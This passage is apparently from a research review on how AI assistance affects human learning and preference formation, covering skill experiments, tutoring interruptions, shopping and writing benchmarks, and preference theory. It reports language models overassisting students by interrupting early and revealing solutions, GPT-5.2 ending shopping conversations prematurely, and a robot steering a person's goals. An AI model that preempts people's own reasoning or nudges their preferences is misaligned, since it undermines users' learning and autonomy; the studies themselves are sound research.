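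Calculating when to teach is easier than getting someone to learn. Tian and colleagues tried teaching with a robot arm that plans using both its own position and the operator's beliefs about it. The arm can then choose a movement partly for its effect on what the operator will believe next. The researchers trained a neural network to model how those beliefs change, instead of assuming a rule, using data from 12 people who were learning to steer the arm without help.

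Ten other people then steered the arm to four targets on a table with hand gestures. The software made the arm drift consistently in one direction, and people had to learn to correct for it. In one condition the robot carried out their commands unchanged, and in the other it altered them to teach people about the drift. At first it exaggerated the drift, presumably to make it easier to notice. Tian and colleagues found that people's commands were closer to the ideal ones when the robot was teaching them (p = 0.001). The group was small and entirely technical. The study took measurements only during the sessions, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasted.

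A much larger project had less success with learning than with accuracy. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recorded 142 people making decisions about exercise prescriptions. The researchers randomly varied the type of AI support, for example between a recommendation with an explanation and an explanation alone. They then used an algorithm to work out from these records which support to give to whom and when. They optimized one version for correct decisions at the time and another for correct answers to later questions.

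In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the first version reliably improved decisions. The second produced significantly more learning than the first only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the signal was weak and that none of the available types of support reliably helps people learn. If so, a better rule for choosing among them wouldn't solve the problem.

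### What happens when the help stops

Help that improves people's answers now can leave them worse at answering on their own. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, for which 1,222 people were recruited in total. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the problem and solution already loaded, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The control groups did all the problems without AI.

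| Experiment | Solved at the end, after AI help | Solved at the end, control | Skipped at the end, after AI help | Skipped at the end, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 667 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 201 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Its analysis left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. The second experiment screened people with a pretest taken without AI instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

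How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. People chose how to use it, so these results may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had performed similarly on the pretest.

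Part of the effect is probably missed practice, since the control group had worked through the earlier problems themselves. The extra skipping suggests that people who had been given answers were also less willing to try, because the only advantage of skipping over guessing wrong was that it saved effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues propose that instant answers make unaided work feel slower than it used to. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. But pay didn't depend on the answers, and a person with more at stake might try harder. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterward, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

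*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) used logic puzzles to try to separate the help itself from the thinking it replaces. Its 124 participants arranged six objects according to five clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three groups, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no help, and the other two could give up 0.1 or 0.18 points to learn the correct position of one random object.

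Participants tended to get better at the puzzles, but those with cheap help improved least. Between the first and last phases, the number of correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence for a difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). In the final phase all three groups were equally accurate, but participants who had previously had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without help.

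People who were worse at the puzzles to begin with tended to improve more. So did people who spent more of the middle phase thinking before asking for anything. Wu and colleagues estimate that one more minute of such thinking, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. After they adjusted for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict improvement. This fits the results for people who asked GPT-5 for hints, and it has the same weakness, since nobody was randomly assigned to think for longer. The estimate is also uncertain, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

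### How soon and how much to help

If thinking first protects learning, an assistant should sometimes wait. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do. A "teacher" read a student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. On 30 brain teasers, four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, interrupted 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through the reasoning. Human teachers interrupted 74% of the time, about three-quarters of the way through. The models' messages gave away the full solution 14% of the time and nearly all of it another 45%, compared with 5% and 30% for the human teachers.

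The models interrupted students in 72% of the cases where the student would have reached the right answer alone, compared with 37% for people. When the models were shown the whole attempt and whether it was correct, the rate fell to zero. Much of the unnecessary help therefore came from interrupting before it was clear whether the student needed it. Telling the models to interrupt only if truly necessary made little difference.

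The students were language models, so the study measures how assistants behave and can't show what people would learn. Over a larger set of 1,500 problems, 25.5% of the interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the opposite. In a smaller follow-up test, the interruptions didn't consistently help the simulated students with new problems that needed the same skill. Teo and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and newer models may wait longer before interrupting.

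Whether early help narrows people's later exploration is still mostly a theoretical question. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) compares two modelled people who get the same amount of help, one at the start and the other after exploring alone for a while. In the model, help steers a person towards one approach, more strongly if they have found few alternatives. The narrowing fades once the help ends.

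Call the rate at which a person discovers alternatives $g$ and the rate at which the narrowing fades $r$. Each person has one period of length $L$ with help and one without. Early help has its full effect, but by the end that effect has faded by a factor of $e^{-rL}$. Late help has had no time to fade, but it was weaker from the start by a factor of $e^{-gL}$, because the person had already found alternatives. The ratio of early to late narrowing at the end is therefore

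$$e^{(g-r)L}.$$

If $g$ is 0.2 a day, $r$ is 0.05 a day and each period lasts ten days, early help leaves about 4.5 times as much narrowing as late help. Half of that narrowing is gone two weeks later. If the rates are swapped, late help leaves about 4.5 times as much as early help. Battu proposes an experiment, but offers no data, in which two groups get identical help, one early and one late, and then work alone. If the groups then explored equally widely, the theory would be wrong for that kind of task.

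### Skills and tastes

Nearly all of this evidence is about learning skills or facts that other people already know, such as how to add fractions. But nobody can look up whether a particular person will like durian.

Lost experience is the mechanism most likely to carry over from learning skills to learning preferences. A person who is given the answer to a fraction problem doesn't practise fractions, and a person whose assistant overrides their request for a new café learns nothing about that café. But while solving a problem for someone takes the practice away, ordering them an unfamiliar lunch gives them the experience they need. The harm found in the skill experiments is therefore a reason to worry about assistants that keep people with what they know, but it is much weaker evidence about assistants that arrange for people to try things.

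Reduced exploration probably carries over to diners too. The slot-machine players changed their later choices in response to advice they had turned down, and there is no obvious reason diners wouldn't. An early suggestion could narrow someone's search for a favorite café, or widen it by adding places they had never heard of.

The loss of persistence may not carry over as easily to learning what one wants. People skip fractions to avoid effort, but trying a new café takes little effort, though people may need some patience to find out whether they like a musical instrument or a new job. The skill experiments seem more relevant when someone must reason hard to work out a preference, as the school leaver choosing between librarian and coal miner does. An assistant that supplied the answer could replace that reasoning, as it does with a logic puzzle.

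Teaching people about their own tastes also differs from teaching them facts, because the assistant doesn't know the right answer. The algorithm that chooses medical tests knows their true weights, and a robot can know how its own arm moves, so both can tell when the person has learned. This difference is easy to miss in the mathematics. Tian and colleagues' simulations use the same equations for an operator's beliefs about a robot and for the operator's goals. In one simulation, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot is rewarded only for finishing the task with little intervention, not for changing the person's mind. It still pushes hard towards the empty tray at first, because it will have less to correct once the person wants that tray too.

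In that example the robot is right, because the other trays are full. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the person's real aim may never have changed, only their idea of how to achieve it. If all three trays had been empty and the robot had simply favored one, the equations would have been the same.

Experiments in which people learn about their own tastes are rare. The closest is probably *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), in which Liu, Zhou and colleagues treated five comic series as the arms of a bandit and used readers' enjoyment of each comic, rated on a nine-point scale, as the reward. They chose comics because most people don't have strong feelings about them beforehand, as they do about music. Some participants picked the next series themselves, some got recommendations from a bandit algorithm such as UCB, and some read the comics in a fixed order.

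Two of the fixed orders contained the same number of comics from each series, but the average rating of one series differed by 0.57 points between the two orders (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), in sessions of less than half an hour. The standard bandit model assumes that each series has a fixed average rating, so the order should make no difference. The readers may have been discovering how much they liked the series, growing tired of it, or comparing it with whatever came before. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

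Liu, Zhou and colleagues also asked people to recall their earlier ratings. The group that enjoyed its comics least, whose recommendations came from one particular algorithm, also recalled its ratings least accurately. This is only one comparison between groups, but memory matters because a person who forgets what they thought of an option has to try it again.

This experiment didn't test whether help changes what people learn about their tastes, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. A good first test would use the comics. Researchers could give each reader an assistant that follows every request, one that follows the most-frequent-choice rule, or one that schedules trials of neglected series, then remove it and let people choose alone. The results would be hard to score because, unlike with fractions, researchers wouldn't know the right answers in advance. They would have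 to compare people's choices with the ratings those people gave later, which can depend on the order in which the assistant showed them the comics.

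## Conversational assistants for users without formed preferences

The advisers in the slot-machine experiment could only point to a machine. A conversational assistant can also ask people what they want, show them options and explain things they don't know. When a request leaves something open, most assistants ask a clarifying question, which helps only if the person has an answer.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots without knowing much about hiking. They can name a size, a price and a color, but not how deep the lugs on the sole should be, because they have never heard of lugs and don't know that the depth affects which terrain they can safely walk on. If an assistant asks anyway, they will either say they don't know or guess. The assistant may then search as if lug depth didn't matter to them, or rule out the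 right boots because of the guess.

A short explanation of what lugs do would let this person form a preference. In other cases, people need to see an example first. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets a neutral, formal draft. They ask for a "unique tone" but can't say which. The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. After several more turns, they realize they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. An open question about tone couldn't have produced that answer at the start, but a question that named this tone might have, because it would have worked as a small example.

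Even experienced chatbot users can have trouble saying what they want. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who use chatbots intensively at work. Many couldn't put what they wanted into words until the study sessions made them think about it.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues turn this into a model called CoPref. Each simulated user has a target item, such as a particular dress, and wants the value that this item has on every feature. But the user starts out aware of only a few of these preferences. The preference state $S_t$ is the set of features on which the user has formed a preference by turn $t$. Most earlier models assume an expert, whose preference state contains every feature from the beginning. In CoPref it grows when the assistant brings up a feature in the right way:

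$$S_{t+1}=S_t\cup\{f:\text{the message in turn }t\text{ covers }f\text{ in a way that suits its type}\}.$$

The three types come from the economics of information.

| Type of feature | Example | Does a question work? | Does showing items work? | Does an explanation work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | yes | yes | yes |
| Experience | How loose a fit looks good | no | yes | no |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | no | no | yes |

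Suppose a shopper has told the assistant only their budget, and the assistant asks about color, fit and fabric. If color is a search feature for them, they answer the question about color but are unsure about fit and fabric. The assistant then shows two dresses and describes the fit and fabric of each. The shopper can then tell which fit they want, but they still don't know what "lyocell" is. They form a preference about fabric only when the assistant explains how the two materials differ.

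Saracay and colleagues tested the idea by asking 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. A form asked everyone about the same ten features, including price, neckline and material. People could answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature was the same type for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of features to ask about without offering help.

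The study shows that people who can't answer a question can often answer it a moment later, after getting help. It doesn't show how much the help contributed, because nobody was asked the same question again without help. It also can't show that examples work better than explanations, since people chose which kind of help they got and used the two for different features. Any written preference counted as a success, however weakly the person held it, and nobody had to buy or wear the sweater.

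CoPref also assumes that one good explanation is enough. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who learn more gradually. They can be unaware of a concept, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or sure of it. A good explanation moves them up by at most one step, so going from unaware to sure takes at least three explanations. An explanation has little effect if the user lacks the background for it or if the assistant introduces too many new ideas at once. In one example, a doctor and a patient ask the same question about lymphoma and get the same dense reply, but only the doctor learns from it.

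Lee and colleagues compared their simulator with 705 conversations between real people and assistants. When people rated one assistant clearly higher than another, the simulator picked the same one 73–74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This moderately supports the more gradual picture, which suggests that explaining ten features of a hiking boot in one message would fail with the people who need the explanations.

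### A benchmark that scores the user and the assistant together

CoShop is a shopping benchmark with CoPref users. It has 100 simulated users each for clothing, films and books, all modelled on real customers, and each user's target is the last item that the customer bought or rated highly. On average, a clothing shopper starts with preferences on about 4 of the 37 features that apply to the target, and a film viewer with about 2 of 88. Each task has four stages:

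1. Conversation. The assistant has up to five turns, in which it can ask 20 questions and show 10 items.
2. Research. It searches the catalogue, which has between 27,000 and 39,000 items, and can retrieve up to 250 of them.
3. Report. It recommends and describes five items.
4. Selection. The user picks one, judging only by the features in their final preference state.

The score, team accuracy, is the share of users who pick their target, so the assistant can find the right item and the team can still fail. Suppose the target dress is among the five, but two of the others also match every preference the user has formed. The user has to guess among the three and picks the target only one time in three.

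Saracay and colleagues published the results in June 2026. The table shows team accuracy for clothing in three conditions. In the first, the assistant gets all the user's preferences at the start. In the second, the user can answer any question. The third uses CoPref users, and the final column shows the share of their preferences that these users had formed by the end of the conversation.

| Model | All preferences given | Questions are enough | CoPref users | Share of preferences formed |
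|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% | 48% |

GPT-5.2's 56% was the highest score for CoPref users in any of the three domains. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest scores in the other two, with 46% for films and 20% for books. Its users also formed more of their preferences than users of any other model.

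Averaged over the three domains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94.3% with all preferences given to 27.6% after a conversation of up to five turns with CoPref users, whose preferences are still unformed. It scored about 51% with users who could answer every question, so nearly two-thirds of the fall came from the difficulty of learning dozens of preferences in a few turns rather than from unformed preferences. The remaining 24 points are the extra loss when users can't answer every question. Two of the five models didn't show this extra loss on films, where they did slightly better with CoPref users than with users who could answer everything.

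### Two ways to fail

GPT-5.2 left the target out of its five recommendations in 35 of the 100 clothing tasks. In another 9 it included the target, but the user picked something else. To find out why users passed over the target, Saracay and colleagues repeated the selection stage with changes.

One cause was that some assistants' reports left out features or got them wrong, so the user couldn't recognize the right item. When complete catalogue descriptions replaced the assistants' reports, users of gpt-oss-120b made much better choices, and users of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made slightly better ones.

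The other cause was that users still didn't know enough about what they wanted. When they received complete descriptions and all of their preferences, they chose even better. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, missing preferences explained most of the gap between how often the assistant found the item and how often the user picked it. A search based on only a few preferences also matches too many items, which helps explain why assistants so often failed to find the right one.

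The assistants should have described the items they showed more fully. For the average clothing shopper, a question can settle only about 17% of the relevant features, while an example can settle about 75% if its description mentions them. One example can also cover many features at once. In a typical conversation the assistants showed between five and eight items, but their descriptions often just repeated what the user had already asked for. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with ones that listed every catalogue feature, GPT-4.1 mini's users formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, averaged over the three domains, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

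GPT-5.2 wasted a fifth of its questions asking users to confirm something they had already said. One user wanted a plain black T-shirt, and after floral designs came up, GPT-5.2 asked in a single message whether they were "still set on" eight points, from the crew neck to the price. It also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, leaving most of the user's preferences unformed.

None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. The setup may have discouraged them, because the instructions told assistants to keep their messages brief, while the software that tracked users' learning counted an explanation only if it spent at least a paragraph on a single feature. With clothing, an assistant that explained nothing could still have helped users form about 75% of their preferences, but the best model reached 54%, so missing explanations weren't the main problem there.

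CoShop is probably harsher than real shopping in one respect. It accepts only one item out of tens of thousands, although most people would be happy with any of several. On a score that gives credit for similar items, GPT-5.2 got 92 out of 100 for clothing. A random pick from the 500 closest matches to the opening request got 68.

The feature types are also less realistic than the sweater study suggests. Saracay and colleagues inferred them from purchase histories, treating a feature as a search feature if the customer had chosen the target's value much more often than expected from the catalogue. Oddly, this means that all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they know which author they want, and all 100 clothing shoppers have to see examples before they know whether they want something waterproof. The benchmark is good evidence that assistants describe items badly and stop too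 early, but weaker evidence about how often a particular question would fail with a real person.

Nobody seems to have published CoShop scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The software page for *Beyond expert users* explains how to test a model but has no leaderboard. The software's simulated users now run on Claude Haiku 4.5 by default instead of gpt-oss-120b, which the original tests used, so new scores might not be directly comparable with the old ones.

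### Training an assistant to help people discover what they want

Kim and colleagues train assistants for this task as well as testing them. In their model, a user's wishes, which they call intents, form a tree that runs from general to specific. A user who wants a story might start with "includes an animal", which leads to "includes a pet", which branches into "a cat" and "indoors". Users can ask only for intents they have discovered, and they can't discover an intent before the one above it. Someone who has discovered only "includes a pet" can't ask for a cat, but might say they would like a different kind of pet.

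The trees come from existing stories, articles and drawings. A language model lists the specific requirements a work meets and then generalizes them step by step. The average work produces about 27 intents in five or six trees. The simulated user would therefore be satisfied with something very like the original but doesn't know it yet.

An intent becomes discovered in one of two ways:

- Direct match. The assistant writes something that satisfies the intent, or asks about it specifically. The user discovers it at once.
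- Near misses. Each related option that doesn't match adds 0.25 points to a running score. When the score passes a threshold, the intent goes from undiscovered to emerging, which means that the user can hint at it. After passing the threshold a second time, the user has discovered it. The threshold is a random number between 0 and 1, set separately for each intent.

Suppose the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6. A story with a cat in it reveals the intent immediately. If the assistant instead offers a dog, then a rabbit, then a hamster, the score reaches 0.75 after the third animal, and the user begins to suggest something a bit different. After three more wrong animals, they know they want a cat. Averaged over all thresholds, five near misses, shown one at a time, have the same effect as one direct match. This rule lets people learn what they want by seeing what they don't want, as the person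 with the essay did, whereas CoPref has no such process.

During training, the assistant gets a reward after each response. If $I_t$ is the set of intents discovered by turn $t$ and $n$ is the length of the response in tokens (short pieces of text), the reward in the main training data is

$$|I_{t+1}|-|I_t|-\min\{0.001\,\max(0,\,n-250),\,1\}.$$

A 650-token response that reveals two intents scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 after the length penalty. The penalty never exceeds 1, so even a very long response scores at least 0 if it reveals one intent. Length determines which of two responses scores higher only when both reveal the same number of intents, including zero.

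### Offering options and refining one

An assistant can offer several different options or refine a single draft. Offering options helps when the user is vague, because one of them may match an intent the user hasn't discovered yet. Refining a draft helps afterwards, because users can discover more specific intents only after they have discovered the general ones. For example, a user who hasn't realized that they want a pet gains little from a choice between tabby and black cats.

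Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Qwen3 8B from 2025. Before training, Qwen nearly always refined. In creative writing, 91% of its sequences of three consecutive responses contained only single drafts. After it was trained to imitate the best simulated conversations, it often did the opposite, and 43% of the sequences contained only options or questions. Further training, first on pairs of better and worse responses and then by reinforcement learning on the reward, produced a more even mixture. That version discovered the most intents in creative writing.

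The table compares each model's best trained version with the best of three alternatives: the original model, the same model instructed to help users discover their intents, and CollabLLM, an earlier assistant trained to ask follow-up questions. CollabLLM is a version of Llama, so it appears only in the Llama comparison. The score excludes intents that every model discovered or that none did.

| Task | Llama, best alternative | Llama, best trained version | Qwen, best alternative | Qwen, best trained version |
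|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

More exploration isn't always better, even in a simulation designed to reward discovery. In technical writing, training gave Llama no advantage except that its responses were 11% shorter. Kim and colleagues think this is because news articles share a standard structure, which an assistant has to get right first, while the trained model kept offering variations on it.

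The comparison also favors the trained models a little, because it takes the best of three or four versions in each case. On drawing, one trained version of Qwen scored 42.6, below the untrained model's 47.0. But Llama's gains persisted when Kim and colleagues ran the simulated users on other language models and changed the discovery rule. Llama also improved on a separate test in which users know exactly what they want, so it can't just have learned to exploit one simulator.

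Instructions alone lowered Llama's scores in all three tasks because it mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer. Qwen, given the same instructions, offered concrete options, and its scores rose in both kinds of writing. These results fit the idea that open questions fail when preferences are unformed, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because the simulator's rules make those questions fail.

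The test with people is less convincing than the simulations. Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants, all based on Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the instructed version. Each group had about 25 people, so these shares correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people. The difference between the trained model and the original is therefore one person, and even the three-person difference between the trained model and the instructed version could easily be chance.

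Some people felt that the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardized. One complained that it had removed an idea when asked to adjust it. The ratings don't show whether people had discovered what they wanted or just liked what they got, or whether they could have written better on their own the next day.

### How these models differ from the bandit models

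CoPref and DiscoverLLM describe the same general situation as the assistive bandit but make very different assumptions about how people find out what they want.

| Model | What the assistant controls | What the person experiences | How they learn | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive bandit | Which arm to execute | That arm's reward | Gradually, from rewards that vary by chance | Each arm's average reward |
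| CoPref | What to ask, show, explain and recommend | Descriptions of items and features | At once, from one suitable message | The target item and the type of each feature |
| DiscoverLLM | What to ask, suggest and write | Questions, options and drafts | At once from a match, or slowly from near misses | The tree of intents |

The biggest difference from the bandit models is that users in the conversational models never form a wrong preference, though they may not yet know what they want. A bandit learner who has a stiff neck on their only day with the best desk layout can avoid it for years. A CoPref user who sees one dress described properly from then on knows correctly which fit they want, so the assistant never needs to show them anything twice. Real shoppers can be put off by one badly lit photograph, and an assistant can't practice noticing this with either conversational model.

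People also risk much less by exploring in a conversation. To learn about a café, someone has to risk a bad lunch, while looking at ten dresses takes only time and attention. An assistant that talks can therefore cover far more options than one that orders lunches. But people can't learn all their preferences from descriptions. In economics, an experience feature is normally one that buyers can judge only after using the product, such as whether a boot pinches after ten miles. CoPref instead uses the term for anything people recognize when they see it. The bandit is still the better model for preferences that depend on use, because people have to try the product to discover them.

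The assistant's inference is also easier. CoPref users truthfully say what they want as soon as they know it, so the assistant only has to keep the conversation going until then and doesn't have to infer from a series of choices whether they enjoyed something.

A conversational assistant can keep someone from learning about a feature by never bringing it up, just as an assistant that overrides requests for a new café can keep someone from learning about the café. One CoShop user wanted a round-necked dress and told GPT-5.2 that they weren't sure about sleeves yet and were flexible about color. GPT-5.2 noted both as open and proposed moving on to the search, treating a preference that hadn't formed yet as no preference.

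Sometimes a user has no fixed preference between two options. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, distinguish this from the case where the assistant lacks data about the user. A question is useful when data is missing, but when there is no fixed preference, more questions may never produce a stable answer. The assistant might then do better to alternate between acceptable options or choose the one that is easiest to reverse. CoShop leaves out features on which the target implies no preference, so it doesn't test whether an assistant can recognize that a user has no preference and stop asking.

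### The assumption that formed preferences last

In both CoPref and DiscoverLLM, users can form new preferences but never forget or change the ones they have. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption about knowledge within a session. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but Saracay and colleagues point out that it makes their users easier to help than real ones.

Kim and colleagues checked the assumption against the 75 conversations from their writing study and found real reversals in 4 of them (5.3%). One person who had wanted fantasy asked for something grounded in reality, and another switched from free verse to rhyme. A sample of 75 only narrows the true rate for such conversations to between about 2% and 13%. If the rate is in that range, the assumption is a reasonable approximation for a short writing task.

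The figure is probably too low. Reviewers checked only the conversations that a language model had flagged as possibly containing a reversal, so any that the model missed went uncounted. The figure also covers only changes that users put into words, so it would omit someone who lost interest in rhyme without saying so. The whole task took about 15 minutes on average, which left users little time to change their minds.

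Chat interfaces may also discourage people from changing direction. Seven of the eight heavy users Amin and colleagues studied had trouble exploring an alternative without losing their earlier work or cluttering the conversation. Some copied everything into a new chat, and one described a chat full of half-finished ideas. If going back is that awkward, people may stick with a choice they would otherwise have reversed.

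Preferences change over longer periods, and assistants have trouble tracking the changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with long simulated histories in which a life event alters what the user wants. In a sample of 200 items where the history implied the change without stating it, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated preference 76 times and Gemini 4 Argon 47 times. Even when the user also stated the new preference in one plain sentence, GPT-6 Astra got only 33 of its 76 right and Gemini 4 Argon 27 of its 47.

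DiscoverLLM assumes that a simulated user never drops a preference once it is discovered, which also affects what its training rewards. An assistant that gets someone excited about a fantasy setting earns a point for the discovery. If the person would have dropped the idea two turns later, a reward that followed their real preferences would take the point back, but under this assumption the assistant keeps it. Training of this kind therefore doesn't reward an assistant for considering whether a preference will last, or for making it easy for the person to change their mind.

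## If preferences are formed or changed by the help itself

In the bandit models, each arm's average reward is fixed, so there is a right answer about the new café even if someone is wrong about it for years. The conversational models make a similar assumption. Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, yet each user has a target item from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery rather than construction, so their assistant can't lead users towards wants they weren't already disposed to have.

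When a person tries something and ends up preferring it, one of three things may have happened:

- They discovered a stable taste. One author of *Preference Discovery* expected to dislike celeriac and found that she liked it.
- They constructed a preference that didn't exist before. *Constructing Stable Preferences* uses the example of buying a stroller. An inexperienced buyer has to work out how much its weight matters compared with its other features.
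- They changed a preference they already had. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food.

An assistant that sees only requests can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the person used to ask for one thing and now asks for another. Scheduled trials correct a bad first impression in the assistive bandit, but they could give a different person a new taste.

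### Are the preferences already there?

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them in unfamiliar situations, and that with enough practice and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along.

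Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that Plott took rational choices for granted and looked for psychological explanations only when people chose badly. Kahneman compared this to studying eyesight by explaining only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly in clear air. Similarly, stable choices need an explanation, and a stable preference that existed from the start is only one possible explanation.

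The experiments are inconclusive. Sugden and his collaborators tested the hypothesis and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after repeated, paid practice. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed and cite several experiments in which choices moved towards the rational benchmark. A 2001 study by Sugden and two colleagues is cited for both findings, which is possible because people can become more consistent without becoming fully consistent.

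Even if a person's preferences converged, that wouldn't prove the person was discovering preferences they already had. Experienced stroller buyers, for example, have firmer preferences than beginners, and *Constructing Stable Preferences* attributes this to preferences consolidating over time.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarizes the argument, made by Paul Slovic, James Bettman and other decision researchers, that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever comparisons and wording are at hand. They view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. Their preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Plott could call these beginners' errors, but if they were, practice should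 remove them, and in Sugden's experiments it often didn't.

Choosing can also change what people like. After a choice, people tend to place more value on the option they took and less on the one they rejected. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for anyone still learning what they want.

*Preference Discovery* reports an experiment on how people discover preferences that are fixed in advance. Its 646 participants spent a budget on fictional fruits, each with a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, or on bread worth 65. They started with a rough guess of each fruit's value and learned the exact value by buying one unit. Someone who guesses that a 75-point fruit is worth 55 may always buy bread instead, losing 10 points a unit for the whole game. Participants' choices settled down, but some fruits remained untried.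 *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, showing that choices eventually stabilize, though not necessarily at the person's true preferences. So stable choices are weak evidence that people know what they like. The experiment can't show whether real tastes exist in advance, because the researchers assigned the values.

In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) measured people's actual enjoyment of music. In each of 50 rounds, 140 people picked one of four musical styles, heard a one-minute sample and rated it out of ten. About half chose among familiar styles such as rap and jazz, and the rest among traditional music from four parts of the world. After about 12 rounds, both groups concentrated more on their favorites. For African music, the estimated average gap between people's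 expectations and their underlying taste shrank from 2.28 points to 0.43.

The shrinking gap is consistent with discovery, but it isn't independent evidence that people had a stable underlying taste, because Lévy-Garboua and colleagues assumed one in their statistical model. Enjoyment of the familiar styles also fell, from an average rating of 5.82 in rounds 13–25 to 5.47 in the second half, which the researchers attribute to people tiring of what they heard most.

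A more direct test would randomly vary which styles people hear first, then let everyone choose freely for several weeks. The groups should end up with similar favorites if people are discovering stable tastes, but should continue to differ if early experience creates those tastes. The comic-reading experiment found that order affected ratings, but only within a single session.

### Experiences that change the person judging them

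In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices that teach people what an experience is like and also change what they value. People who taste durian for the first time learn whether they like it without changing their values, but having a first child may also change what they care about most. They can't predict how good parenthood would be for them, and they may later judge the decision by different values from the ones they had when they made it. Paul suggests that people can still reasonably choose such an experience if they want to find out who they would become.

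Someone might ask an assistant about a career, a religion or a place to live. Trying one of these could change the standard by which the person judges the trial, though trying a new lunch rarely would.

### Regret without a fixed benchmark

If the rewards depend on the person's current tastes, $\theta$, the best arm may change with them, so there is a different regret for each set of tastes:

$$R_\theta(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_k\mu_k(\theta)-\mu_{a_t}(\theta)\right).$$

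Here $\mu_k(\theta)$ is the average reward of arm $k$ for someone with tastes $\theta$, and $a_t$ is the arm the assistant executed in round $t$.

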